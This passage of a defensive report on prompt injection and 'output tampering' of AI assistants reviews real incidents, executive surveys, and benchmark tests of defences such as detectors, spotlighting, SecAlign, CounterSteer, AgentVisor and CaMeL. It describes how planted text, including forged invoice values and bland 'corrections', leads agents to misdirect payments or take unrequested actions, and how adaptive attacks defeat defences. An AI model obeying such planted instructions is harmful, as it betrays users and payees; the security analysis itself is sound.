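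Neither of these was an actual attack. A timeline in Search Engine Journal includes some real ones. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found research papers containing hidden instructions for AI models to write only positive reviews. Authors from 14 institutions in eight countries had posted the papers online. An author has no authority over a reviewer's verdict, so this is output tampering by almost any definition, and its victim would be an editor who took the review as an honest judgement. The attack would work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a model and passed on its opinion.

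The most recent case in the timeline is from July and August 2026, when hidden instructions appeared in a US court filing. They were presumably meant for any AI tool the court or the opposing lawyers might use to summarise it. No software vendor had to respond, because the instructions were in a document and could have been meant for any model. The court sanctioned the plaintiff, so a court can penalise an attempt whether or not any model follows the instructions.

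The timeline also includes an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers used Google Calendar invitations to make an AI system open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. Because the attack changed what the system did, and not only what it told someone, it is closer to an attack on an agent that makes payments.

In the demonstrations, the researchers could see the model's output, so they know the attack worked. In the actual attacks, somebody found the planted text in a document, but what a model later did with it is usually unknown. The nine malicious relays described in the previous section are an exception. They were run by real operators, and the researchers who sent test requests through them received altered answers.

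### Confirmed losses

None of these measurements or cases includes a confirmed loss from output tampering, meaning an identified company that acted on an altered answer and could put a figure on the damage. The closest is the small theft of cryptocurrency through one of the relays, which did not require altering an answer. Other public sources may report confirmed losses.

Such a loss would also be easy to misclassify. Suppose the packaging company's €18,400 goes to the wrong account. The company would probably find out some weeks later, when the real supplier asked why it had not been paid. Somebody in accounts would see that the bank details on the invoice were not the usual ones and report an ordinary invoice fraud. To recognise output tampering, they would have to find out that the approver had relied on the assistant's note, and then recover what the assistant had read and written that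 day. If the company had not kept those logs, it could not establish the cause even if it suspected the assistant. A company that did identify the tampering would have little reason to disclose it.

This argument has limits, because it could be used to explain away the absence of evidence for almost any threat. A criminal who found a dependable way to redirect payments through a popular assistant would want to use it repeatedly, giving victims, banks and insurers a chance to notice the pattern. Large, repeated losses would be hard to keep secret for long, but occasional small losses and contracts awarded to the second-best supplier could continue for years without anyone connecting them to an AI tool.

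## What surveys of executives and security staff report

A company that would never publish a loss may still admit to one in an anonymous survey, so surveys could help fill this gap. The ideal survey would ask executives about a list of AI risks that included an attacker changing the outputs or actions of the company's AI tools. No large survey of executives appears to have published such a question, so any estimate of how executives rank output tampering has to rely on their answers to slightly different questions.

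### Two surveys without the option

Deloitte's *5 Paradoxes Shaping the Future of Cyber* reports on a survey of 1,058 business and technology leaders in 43 countries in late 2025. When respondents were asked which tool or technique of attackers concerned them most, ransomware was the most common answer, at 20%, and "misuse of AI" tied for fourth place. "Misuse of AI" could mean using a chatbot to write phishing emails, and none of the answers was about altered output.

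In another question, respondents ranked the three factors that most limit their organisation's ability to respond to cyber issues. One option was "adversarial AI", which Deloitte defines to include both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The option therefore covers data poisoning, but a leader worried only about deepfaked phone calls would also have chosen it.

Adversarial AI was the first choice of 9% of respondents, just behind the shortage of skilled staff (10%), and Deloitte calls it the second leading factor. But only 6% ranked it second and 4% third. Its total across all three ranks is 19%, which places it about eighth of the fourteen factors in Deloitte's chart.

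Beasley, Branson and Pagach, in *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, surveyed 1,735 executives in autumn 2025 for North Carolina State University. They asked only about generative AI as a whole, and 23% of respondents called it a top-ten risk for their organisation. Their report describes seven business uses of AI and the risks of each. Six descriptions mention inaccurate output or errors, but none mentions anyone causing them on purpose. An executive who thinks about AI risk this way would probably mistake an account number swapped by an attacker for an ordinary AI error.

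### The nearest measures

Four other surveys come closer to the topic. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* asked about concerns related to generative AI. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, its 804 respondents included academics and public-sector leaders as well as executives. FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk* reports that 500 senior executives took part and that the survey ran from August to October 2025.

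PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026 for its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). The publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. The consulting firm BCG asked 1,000 senior leaders what had happened to their own AI systems. It released the results in December 2026, and EconoTimes reports them in *BCG Survey Flags Attacks on AI Systems as Defensive Programs Remain Limited*.

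| Survey | Question | Closest answer to output tampering | Share | Share for data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Top concern about generative AI | Technical security of AI systems | 13% | 34% |
| O'Reilly | Main concerns about AI | Prompt injection | 11% | 49% |
| PwC | Threats the organisation is least prepared for | Attacks targeting AI systems | 50% | Not reported |
| BCG | What the organisation has experienced | Manipulation of its own AI systems | 21% | 32% |

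The 13% comes from TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks*, which gives 5% for the year before. "Technical security" is a vague answer, since it could include the theft of a model as well as tampering with one. *GenAI security risks that worry leaders most* (Wanyoike, 2026) lists all six answers for the chief executives in the sample: data leaks (30%), the advancement of adversarial capabilities (28%), technical security (15%), more complex governance (13%), intellectual property (9%) and software supply chains (6%). An executive worried about downloading a poisoned model might reasonably choose software supply chains.

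The second answer is also ambiguous. The World Economic Forum treats it as a concern about attackers who use AI, but Wanyoike takes it to mean AI that someone manipulates to compromise systems. If respondents also read it in both ways, some of those who fear tampering chose that answer instead. Wanyoike also describes data leaks as "affecting 30% of organisations surveyed", but the figure is the share of chief executives whose main worry is leaks, not the share of companies that have had one.

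PwC's question is about preparedness, and a security chief can feel unprepared for an attack but still think it unlikely. A second PwC question, about AI-enabled attacks, is closer to output tampering. Among security and risk leaders, 52% put adversarial attacks among those they were least prepared for, and 52% named data poisoning. *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026) describes adversarial attacks as ones that "subtly alter what an AI system sees to make it answer wrongly". That is output tampering through the model's inputs, although some respondents may have understood the term more broadly.

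Only BCG's figure is about events that happened. Its category includes prompt injection and poisoning, but "encountered" covers failed attacks as well as successful ones. A company could answer yes because it found hidden text in a job application, even if its software had ignored the text. At the rates in the résumé study described earlier, an employer that receives 1,000 applications a year should expect about ten with hidden text, and has roughly an even chance of receiving at least one with a hidden instruction to the model. The 21% may therefore reflect which companies look for manipulation more than which ones attackers have targeted.

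### What the question format explains

The share of executives who name output tampering as an AI risk depends partly on how many risks a survey allows them to name. If 100 executives all consider tampering their third-biggest AI risk, none will name it when they can name only one risk, but all of them will when they can name five.

The World Economic Forum seems to have asked each chief executive for one answer, since the six shares add up to 101%, which rounding would explain. Markovic reports that PwC's respondents ranked their top five preparedness gaps. These different question formats must explain a large part of the difference between 13% and 50%.

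Choose-one questions also complicate comparisons over time, because the shares add up to 100% and one answer can rise only if another falls. The share of World Economic Forum respondents who named adversarial capabilities fell from 47% in the 2025 survey to 29% in 2026. Data leaks gained 12 points and technical security gained 8, rising from 5% to 13%, while the other answers lost a little. The rise in technical security does not prove that anyone became more worried about the security of AI systems, because some respondents may only have become less worried about attackers who use AI.

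Format does not explain everything, though. With six answers and one choice, the average share is about 17%, so technical security, which ranked in the middle at 13%, was slightly below average. The average for PwC's list depends on how many threats it contained. If every security leader named five, the shares add up to 500%. The four most common threats account for 157 points (50, 40, 34 and 33), and no other threat can have more than 33%. The remaining 343 points therefore require at least 11 more threats, which makes at least 15 in all and an average of at most 33%. Attacks on AI systems, at the top of PwC's list, were well above that average.

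The question format is even less likely to explain the low figure for prompt injection in the O'Reilly survey. Respondents must have been able to name more than one concern, because two concerns each got 49% and AI-generated phishing got about a quarter. Only 11%, or about 23 people, named prompt injection. With such a small sample, the share among similar professionals could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 16%, but even 16% would be low.

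The wording of the answers probably affected the results. "Prompt injection" is the technical name for one method of attack, and the same survey also offered answers that describe its consequences. One of the two concerns at 49% was that staff trust AI output nobody has checked. An attacker relies on this habit when a doctored invoice leads the AI to produce a reassuring note. A security manager at the packaging company who was worried about that invoice could choose this answer without ticking "prompt injection".

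Even within one survey, the wording of a question can make executives look alarmed or complacent about AI security. TechRadar reports that 87% of the World Economic Forum's respondents thought AI-related vulnerabilities had increased. In the World Economic Forum's *The view from the top*, which compares chief executives with security chiefs, the chief executives rank AI vulnerabilities second among all cyber risks to their organisations, but only 15% of them chose the technical security of AI systems as their main concern about generative AI.

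Some surveys use answer options too broad to show how many respondents worry about tampering. BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) asked 2,360 executives which three AI risks concerned them most. An executive worried about altered output could have chosen "data privacy and cybersecurity risks" (53%), "lack of control or understanding of AI decisions" (41%) or "technological failure" (38%). Cybersecurity Dive reports that 91% of business leaders in a KPMG survey named "data security, privacy, and risk concerns" as the top influence on their plans, a category that seems broad enough to cover almost any AI problem.

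A related risk can also rank first when a survey gives it a broader name. Gartner (2026) found that risk executives and auditors ranked "information integrity risk" first among emerging risks in the first quarter of the year. Gartner attributes this risk to the spread of AI-enabled decisions and to uncertainty about transparency rules. The risk resembles the consequences of output tampering, but a model's own mistakes could also cause it.

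The highest figures tend to come from questions that don't require respondents to choose between risks. In Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 92% of security leaders were concerned about how the use of AI agents affects security, but they could be concerned about every other risk as well. A better survey would describe an incident in plain words and ask separately how likely it is, how much it would cost and whether the company would notice.

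### Executives, staff and sponsors

In these surveys, job title alone doesn't predict whether respondents see the danger. The chief executives in the World Economic Forum's sample were slightly more likely than respondents as a whole to name technical security (15% against 13%). In the same survey, security chiefs gave ransomware and supply chain disruption as their top two cyber risks, while chief executives put AI vulnerabilities second. The security professionals in O'Reilly's survey gave prompt injection the lowest figure of all, but PwC's high figure also comes from security and technology executives.

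Executives and staff differ more clearly over whether their company is already protected. For *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026), the Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 people who work in IT and IT security whether their organisation had tools or processes to investigate and respond to AI-related threats, such as "misuse of tools that result in data leakage and prompt injection model manipulation". Of the respondents Ponemon calls C-level, 65% said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians.

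Both labels are misleading. Ponemon's "C-level" group includes everyone from supervisor upwards, which is 56% of the sample. Executives and vice presidents are only 6% of the sample, or about one in nine of that group. The other group includes consultants and administrative staff, and only half of its members described themselves as staff or technicians. The finding is therefore mainly about managers and the people below them.

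A gap of 30 points is far too large to be a sampling accident, but it has several possible explanations. Managers may know about tools that their staff have never used. They may also count a written policy as a process, since they were twice as likely to say that their organisation has policies for AI use (81% against 41% of those in companies with a risk-based approach). The question covers both data leakage and prompt injection, so someone whose company can detect only leaks could truthfully answer yes. The two groups also may not work for the same companies.

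Still, the managers also seem to hear about fewer attacks. Only 36% said their organisation had more than one security incident in the past year, compared with 60% of the others. If the two groups work for broadly similar companies, the managers are not hearing about some incidents. About 3% of the people Ponemon approached ended up in the sample, which is another reason for caution about the exact numbers.

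Heimdal's *The State of AI Risk Management for IT leaders* (2026) also found that executives were more confident than practitioners that AI risk was under control. In the United States, 29% of executives and 7% of practitioners were confident. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 18% and 11%.

Most of these organisations have a commercial interest in the results. Heimdal is a security vendor, and OpenText, which paid for the Ponemon survey, sells security software. PwC's report concludes from the gaps it found that "managed services have become essential", and PwC offers such services. This does not mean that anyone invented the numbers, but a sponsor can influence the results by choosing the questions. Asking leaders where they feel least prepared will always produce a list of things they might pay to fix. Deloitte also sells security advice, but it tells its readers that their worries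 about adversarial AI "may be inflated relative to the actual risks posed today".

### Whether a low ranking is a mistake

Suppose the packaging company's finance director ranks data leaks first and output tampering fifth. Whether the ranking is right depends on how often each happens and how much it costs the company.

The figures suggest that leaks are more frequent than manipulation. BCG's respondents reported exposure of sensitive data through their own AI tools or data pipelines about one and a half times as often as manipulation. The security company Check Point, cited by EconoTimes, found that one in 36 prompts from companies to generative AI tools in July 2026 carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Most of those prompts presumably did no harm, but they show how easily an employee can cause a leak without any attacker.

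According to *How CEOs Manage AI Cybersecurity Risks*, the 302 security chiefs BCG surveyed in March 2026 cited data leakage as the greatest AI risk. Their organisations reported an average of 25 incidents involving sensitive data, though it isn't clear how many involved AI. Deloitte suggests that leaders may achieve more today by dealing with accidental data exposure than by concentrating on adversarial AI.

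There is much less evidence on cost, and none of these surveys compares the cost of leaks with the cost of tampering. A leak of customer records can bring fines and lawsuits, and nobody can make the data secret again. One misdirected payment costs the packaging company at most €18,400, and the bank might recover some of it. But a tampered summary that leads a company to sign a bad ten-year contract could easily cost more than a typical leak.

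The best argument that executives underrate tampering is that companies are less likely to notice it than a leak, which software can log and which may come to light when the data turns up for sale. In the BCG figures, 32% of companies reported leaks and 21% reported manipulation. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the share reporting a problem equals the share that had it multiplied by the chance of noticing it. Manipulation would then be as common as leaks if companies were about two thirds as likely to notice it. If they noticed nine in ten leaks but only three in ten cases of manipulation, the true shares would be about 36% for leaks and 70% for manipulation.

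Two thirds is not a demanding threshold, and it seems quite plausible that companies fall below it. Deloitte gives some indirect support, warning that a company with no reported breaches may be bad at detecting them. In its survey, 26% of the organisations with the strongest security reported more than ten breaches in a year, compared with 19% of the middle group, and Deloitte suggests that better detection is the reason. The difference is modest, and the figures cover breaches of every kind.

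However, the calculation is about how many companies encounter manipulation, and many encounters do no damage. Its reasoning, like the point about missing reports of losses, would also apply to any risk that is hard to detect.

How a company uses AI is probably a better guide to its risk than the average ranking. Beasley and colleagues found that 44% of organisations whose business model AI had already changed substantially called AI a top-ten risk, compared with 23% overall. These organisations may have learned about the dangers from experience, in which case the others may be too relaxed. But they also have more at stake, so both groups could be right about their own situation. A firm that uses AI only to draft adverts has good reason to rank output tampering low, but the packaging company has less reason to do so because its assistant drafts payments.

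A company may also rank a risk low and still guard against it. The World Economic Forum reports that 64% of organisations now have a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. In the KPMG survey, nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs. Chief executives in the Forum's survey already put fraud and phishing first among cyber risks, and the controls they have bought against fraud might well stop a doctored invoice too.

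On this evidence, most companies can reasonably rank tampering below data leaks. The disagreement between managers and staff about existing protection is more worrying, because a finance director who believes the company already has a tool against tampering may not require simple checks, such as phoning a supplier before paying a new account. That call takes a few minutes, and a director who ranks tampering fifth can still insist on it.

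## Tests of defences that protect the model from manipulated content

A company can also try to protect the assistant itself, and existing defences do this in four main ways. Detectors screen documents before the model reads them. Marking methods label outside text as data. Training teaches the model which sources to obey. Restrictive designs limit what outside text can influence, even if the model accepts all of it.

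To choose between the defences, the packaging company would want to know how many attacks still succeed, how much ordinary work the assistant can no longer do, and whether the attacks were adaptive. A test that leaves out the lost work can favour a defence that blocks everything, like the monitor mentioned earlier that refuses every call.

Leaving out adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence being tested, can be just as misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks, with plenty of computing power, against 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the 12 proved robust. Some were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content rather than to stop planted text, but both kinds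 of defence need adaptive tests. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) had already criticised the lack of adaptive tests for several published defences.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compares a new defence with several others on the same model and tasks. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, and the 180 fixed attacks came from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which an agent handles banking, travel, chat and office tasks. "Ordinary work kept" is the number of tasks the agent completed with the defence, as a share of the number it completed without it, when nobody was attacking. For the last column, an attacker tried up to 24 wordings in each of 18 cases to slip a false value, such as an amount, into an action the user had asked for.

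| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Ordinary work kept | Cases in which the adaptive attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 | Detector | 48% → 21% | 100% | Not reported |
| PIGuard | Detector | 48% → 1% | 58% | Not reported |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 48% → 42% | 93% | 18 of 18 |
| SecAlign | Training | 34% → 5% | 90% | 1 of 18 |
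| CounterSteer | Changes to internal activity | 48% → 9% | 91% | 13 of 18 |

SecAlign's starting rate is lower because its attack figures come from an older run with a tighter limit on the model's output length.

### Detectors

The software passes each email, web page or invoice to the detector, which is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and of clean text. If the detector gives the text a score above a threshold, the software either deletes the text before it reaches the assistant or stops the task.

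A detector's usefulness depends heavily on its threshold. PIGuard stopped nearly every fixed attack but also blocked 42% of the ordinary work. In the earlier calculation, false alarms took up staff time, but when software deletes whatever the detector flags, a false alarm can leave an invoice unpaid. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with another detector, based on a model called DeBERTa. With no attack under way, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 85% of its AgentDojo tasks without the detector and 40% with it. A detector that is far too strict with one kind of text can apparently still miss most attacks in another. In a separate test of direct prompt injection, the same detector hardly flagged anything, and at least 82% of attacks still succeeded.

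PromptGuard-2 is much less likely to flag clean text, so it did not disrupt ordinary work in Russinovich's comparison. During attacks, however, the agent's score for useful work was 0.31 with the detector and 0.55 without it, because the detector deleted the whole poisoned message, including genuine information the agent needed. Anyone who could add one suspicious sentence to a supplier's invoice could therefore delay its payment, even though they could not redirect it.

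The fixed attacks also make PromptGuard-2 look more effective than it is. In a second adaptive test, called AutoDojo, a program rewrote each attack up to six times after seeing how the defended agent had responded. Against these attacks, PromptGuard-2 did little better than no defence. PIGuard resisted more of them, but with PIGuard the assistant failed at two fifths of its normal work, so the packaging company could hardly use it.

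### Marking untrusted text

Marking, often called spotlighting, is the easiest defence to add. The software puts delimiters around everything a tool returns, and the developer instructs the model to treat whatever is between them as data. As with role tags, nothing forces the model to do so.

In the table, spotlighting barely lowered the success rate of fixed attacks, and the adaptive attacker beat it in all 18 cases. In Ying and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, however, spotlighting cut the success rate of their strongest fixed attack from 45% to 0.3%, although the agent also completed fewer clean tasks (62.5%, down from 85%). The two teams used different models and may have used different forms of marking, so it is unclear which result is more typical. When Nasr and colleagues attacked spotlighting, as few as 1% of fixed attacks worked, but more than 95% of adaptive ones did.

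Marking is also poorly suited to attacks whose text contains no command. In the task-tampering benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that one model, GLM-5, followed planted misreadings of a record 7% of the time without marking and 19% of the time with it. Each percentage comes from roughly 70 runs, so the increase could be partly chance. But labelling a passage as data might well encourage the model to use it as evidence, which would help a thief who writes a false account number on an invoice.

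### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can instead train the model to prioritise the company's instructions over the user's and not to follow instructions in text from a tool. The training data contains documents with planted instructions, each with a good answer that does the user's task and often a bad answer that follows the planted instructions. Training makes the good answer more likely. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of good and bad answers, and the company then runs the retrained model in place of the original.

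SecAlign did best in the table against false values, failing in only one case in 18. However, the test was fairly easy, because the attacker's wordings belonged to families used in SecAlign's training. Nasr and colleagues included a related defence, MetaSecAlign, among the 12 in their study.

It is difficult to train a model to resist attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's approach, warns that a model trained on a limited set of hand-written attacks may still fail against new ones, even in the same scenario. The large laboratories therefore automate the process by having one model invent attacks, training the target model to resist them, and repeating the cycle.

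OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model this way, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in the company's own automated tests, compared with 96.23% for the previous model. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time.

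Gray Swan, which ran the competition described earlier, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks collected from its contests in 2026. An attacker given 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 27.0% for the previous model. The test used existing attacks that nobody had adapted to Astra. The card's section on prompt injection says the training preserves the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks but gives no figure for any loss of that ability.

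Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The company's models have improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of one of its system cards, reports that in another Gray Swan test, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. With 100 attempts, the success rate against Mythos Preview stayed near zero.

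Google DeepMind reports similar results for attacks that people wrote for other models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 1% of attacks taken from Gray Swan's contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team still concluded that the problem was not solved.

Researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker wants it to make one unrelated tool call, such as recording somebody's blood pressure. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The strongest model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) did so in one each.

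Success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. The agents that overcame Gemini 4 Argon's resistance also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker Gemini models attacked it, with 150 attempts, it resisted in almost every scenario. A model can therefore pass every test available at its release and become vulnerable later, when better attackers appear.

These figures probably overstate the risk to the packaging company. The requested actions were harmless, and a model might be less likely to send €18,400 to a stranger than to record a blood pressure reading. The attackers also received detailed feedback after each attempt, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that Google normally puts around its models. However, the attackers were trying to make the agent do something unrelated to its task. Someone who plants a false account number doesn't need to do that, so resistance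 to these attacks is weak evidence of whether an assistant would pay the wrong account.

### Changing the model's internal activity

A language model represents each token with numbers that change from one layer to the next. CounterSteer is based on the idea that these numbers shift in a consistent direction when the model is about to obey a planted instruction, and that pushing them back will stop it from obeying.

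To find the direction, Russinovich of Microsoft starts with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the model follows the planted instruction. The average difference between the model's internal numbers in the two cases is a candidate, which must pass a causal test before use. Subtracting it while the model reads must make the model obey planted instructions less often, and adding it must make the model obey them more often. Neither change may stop the model from doing its work. Most candidates fail, including one that distinguished attacks from clean text very well but whose removal had no effect on what the model did.

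Once a direction has passed, the software subtracts a fixed amount of it from every token that comes from a tool, whether or not the text looks suspicious, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company can use it on an open model it runs itself but not on one it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the main tests, on five open models, CounterSteer cut the success rate of fixed AgentDojo attacks from between 10% and 49% to between 0.6% and 7.9%. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Performance fell somewhat when a model had to reason carefully about the altered text. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, scores on multiple-choice questions placed inside such text fell by 11 percentage points. AutoDojo, which rewrites its attacks, raised the success rate against CounterSteer to about 18% on the two models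 tested most thoroughly, compared with 67% and 73% without a defence.

Russinovich counts two kinds of attack separately, and the difference is crucial for a company that pays invoices. In a tool hijack, planted text makes the agent use a tool the attacker chose. Parameter manipulation is a form of task tampering in which the attacker changes a value, such as the account number for the €18,400. Against fixed attacks hidden in web pages, CounterSteer reduced successful parameter manipulation by more than 80% on each of four models. But an adaptive attacker on gpt-oss-20b found a wording that worked in 13 of 18 cases of parameter manipulation, compared with 3 of 18 for tool hijacks. The most successful wordings were bland corrections that claimed no authority.

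CounterSteer still cut the success rate of a single attempt from 71% without a defence to 30%, but it helped much less when the attacker had 24 tries.

The reason seems to be that the model decides whether to use the false value after it has read the planted text. A classifier given the model's activity while it read that text could not predict whether it would use the false value, but a classifier given its activity as it wrote the value could. In between, the model had typically quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and then adopted it. CounterSteer alters only the text that comes from tools, so it cannot act on the false value once the model has quoted it. Altering the model's activity while it wrote did not help much either, and the defence still failed in 11 of 18 cases.

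All the defences on gpt-oss-20b did worst on AutoDojo's banking tasks, where some users ask the agent to pay whatever amount is on a bill. The most successful attack added a made-up line to the bill, and worked 46% of the time against CounterSteer and 47% against SecAlign. A model that ignores all outside instructions will still include that line in the total, because the user told it to pay the bill. Russinovich therefore recommends combining CounterSteer with rules about which sources may supply a value.

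### Checking actions without reading the documents

AgentVisor, published in April 2026, leaves the assistant exposed to manipulated text but puts a second model between the assistant and its tools to check proposed actions. The checker receives the company's instructions, the user's request, a short structured record of earlier steps, and the proposed action, but never the documents.

For a payment to the packaging supplier, the software would first check whether making payments is part of this assistant's job, then whether a payment serves the user's request, and finally whether the payee and amount match what the user specified or earlier steps established. If any check fails, the software sends the assistant an explanation and a restatement of the user's goal, and the assistant gets one chance to correct itself. Without that chance, a blocked action usually meant a failed task. In one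 test, the assistant completed 67% of its tasks under indirect attack with the correction step and 13% without it.

Ying and colleagues report that AgentVisor cut the attack success rate to 0.65% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by an average of 1.45 percentage points. With GPT-4o, that average combines a loss of 2.9 points in the direct injection tests and no loss in the indirect injection tests. AgentVisor also made tasks take about 40% longer when there was no attack.

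The evidence on indirect injection is weaker than these figures suggest. The test used seven fixed styles of attack, and six of them succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence, so there was little left to prevent. The defence cut the seventh's success rate from 45% to 0.7%. The only adaptive attack used text telling the checker to ignore its security check. This attack failed completely, as one would expect when the checker cannot see the documents. A serious attacker would instead try to propose an action that looks right.

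A forged account number looks like a genuine one. The checker can catch it if the user named the correct account, or if an earlier step looked that account up in the supplier file. If the record of earlier steps shows only that the assistant read the number on the invoice, the payment would match the record and presumably pass.

### CaMeL and the forged account number

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) replaces the checker's judgement with fixed rules and is the best-known defence of this type. When the rules for an action are strict enough, it comes close to the non-interference described earlier. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the system as dividing the work between two language models and a program that tracks every value.

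Suppose an employee types a request to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice. The planning model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, makes the payment and drafts the note to the approver. Because the planning model finishes writing the program before the invoice is opened, nothing on the invoice can add a step to it.

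A second model, which has no tools, then reads the invoice and can only fill in the fields that the program asks for. As in the language of Garby and colleagues, the software labels every value, so the account number is labelled as coming from the invoice. Before the payment goes out, a rule written by the company checks whether values with these labels may be used for it.

If the invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the finance director's emails, the text may completely deceive the reading model, but that model cannot send email and the program has no step that does so. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this an attack on control flow, meaning the choice of which actions to take. CaMeL blocks this attack regardless of how the attacker words the hidden text.

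A forged account number is an attack on data flow. The plan is correct, the reading model copies the number accurately, and the label correctly records that it came from the invoice, so the outcome depends entirely on the company's rule. If the rule accepts account numbers only from the supplier file, the payment stops. If it also accepts them from invoices, the thief gets €18,400 even though CaMeL has worked as designed. The company might have good reasons to accept numbers from invoices, since new suppliers are not in the file yet and old ones sometimes change banks. Zhang and colleagues point out that rules about where a value came from do not establish that it is true.

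Tallam and Miller describe two further gaps in CaMeL. It trusts the user's message, so it would not help against the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, which put the company's instruction into the user's request. It also doesn't examine the text that the assistant shows to people, so the reading model could copy a false reassurance from the invoice into the note that the approver sees.

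The main objection to CaMeL is that it prevents too much legitimate work. In the task-tampering benchmark, the agent completed only 13% of clean tasks with CaMeL, under strict rules that Zhang and colleagues had written to require values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 1.3%, but some of this reduction must be due to inactivity, because an agent that rarely gets as far as a payment has few chances to make a wrong one. For every 100 clean tasks that the agent could complete, about 10 attacks succeeded with CaMeL and 18 without a defence. This ratio is crude, since it mixes runs with and without attacks, but it suggests a much smaller benefit than the attack success rates do.

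Other estimates of the lost usefulness are lower. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, although their reference for this figure leads to an unrelated paper. Garby and colleagues found that the checks halved its usefulness on banking tasks. The loss seems to depend on how strict the rules are and how often a task needs information that only an outsider can supply. For example, paying a regular supplier from the company's own records needs very little outside information, while settling a dispute needs evidence from both sides.

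The task-tampering benchmark includes no adaptive attacks, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a detector, because CaMeL's rules depend on labels rather than wording. An attacker would have to look for a value that the rules allow outsiders to set. A large company with hundreds of connected tools, each with its own rule, may have quite a few such values, and Tallam and Miller warn that the rules can become inconsistent and hard to audit. They suggest reserving the strictest checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers, which should also need a person's approval. Actions that only read information could go ahead after a basic check.

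### Whether layers raise the attacker's cost enough

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation and deliberately did not measure how hard it was to break. Defenders can reasonably reply that real attackers have limited budgets, so several imperfect layers can keep a company safe enough if each makes an attack slower, more expensive or more likely to be noticed. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that companies should combine several defences and not rely only on making the model more robust.

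Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks, the model follows 5% of those that reach it, and a rule fails to block 20% of the resulting actions. If these failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 succeeds.

There is some evidence that extra layers of protection help. According to VentureBeat, a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 reports that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Without those protections, attacks on the same model had succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios they designed themselves. But the attackers in the AgentDojo test used a weaker model, had only 25 attempts and were trying to do something harmful, so it is unclear how much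 of the difference is due to the protections.

The cost argument is weaker when many companies use the same product, because an attacker can reuse a text that works, as in the Gray Swan competition. It is stronger for rules a company writes itself, because outsiders have no copy to practise on.

Layers are also much less useful when they share a weakness. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and only a check on the finished answer held. A detector, delimiters and a well-trained model all depend in some way on the planted text looking like an instruction, and a false account number doesn't look like one. If the detector misses 90% of invoices with false account numbers, the model uses the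 false number in half of those, and the rule accepts any account printed on an invoice, 45% of the attacks succeed despite all three layers. If the rule instead accepts only accounts from the supplier file, none of the attacks can redirect a payment unless the attacker has also altered the file.

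## Tests of defences that check the answer

Checks on a finished answer work even if nobody knows how an error got into it. One example is a rule that accepts only payments to account numbers in the supplier file. Some checks test whether someone changed the answer after the model wrote it, others whether the expected model wrote it, and others whether its content is right. An answer can pass one kind of check and fail another.

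### Whether someone changed the answer

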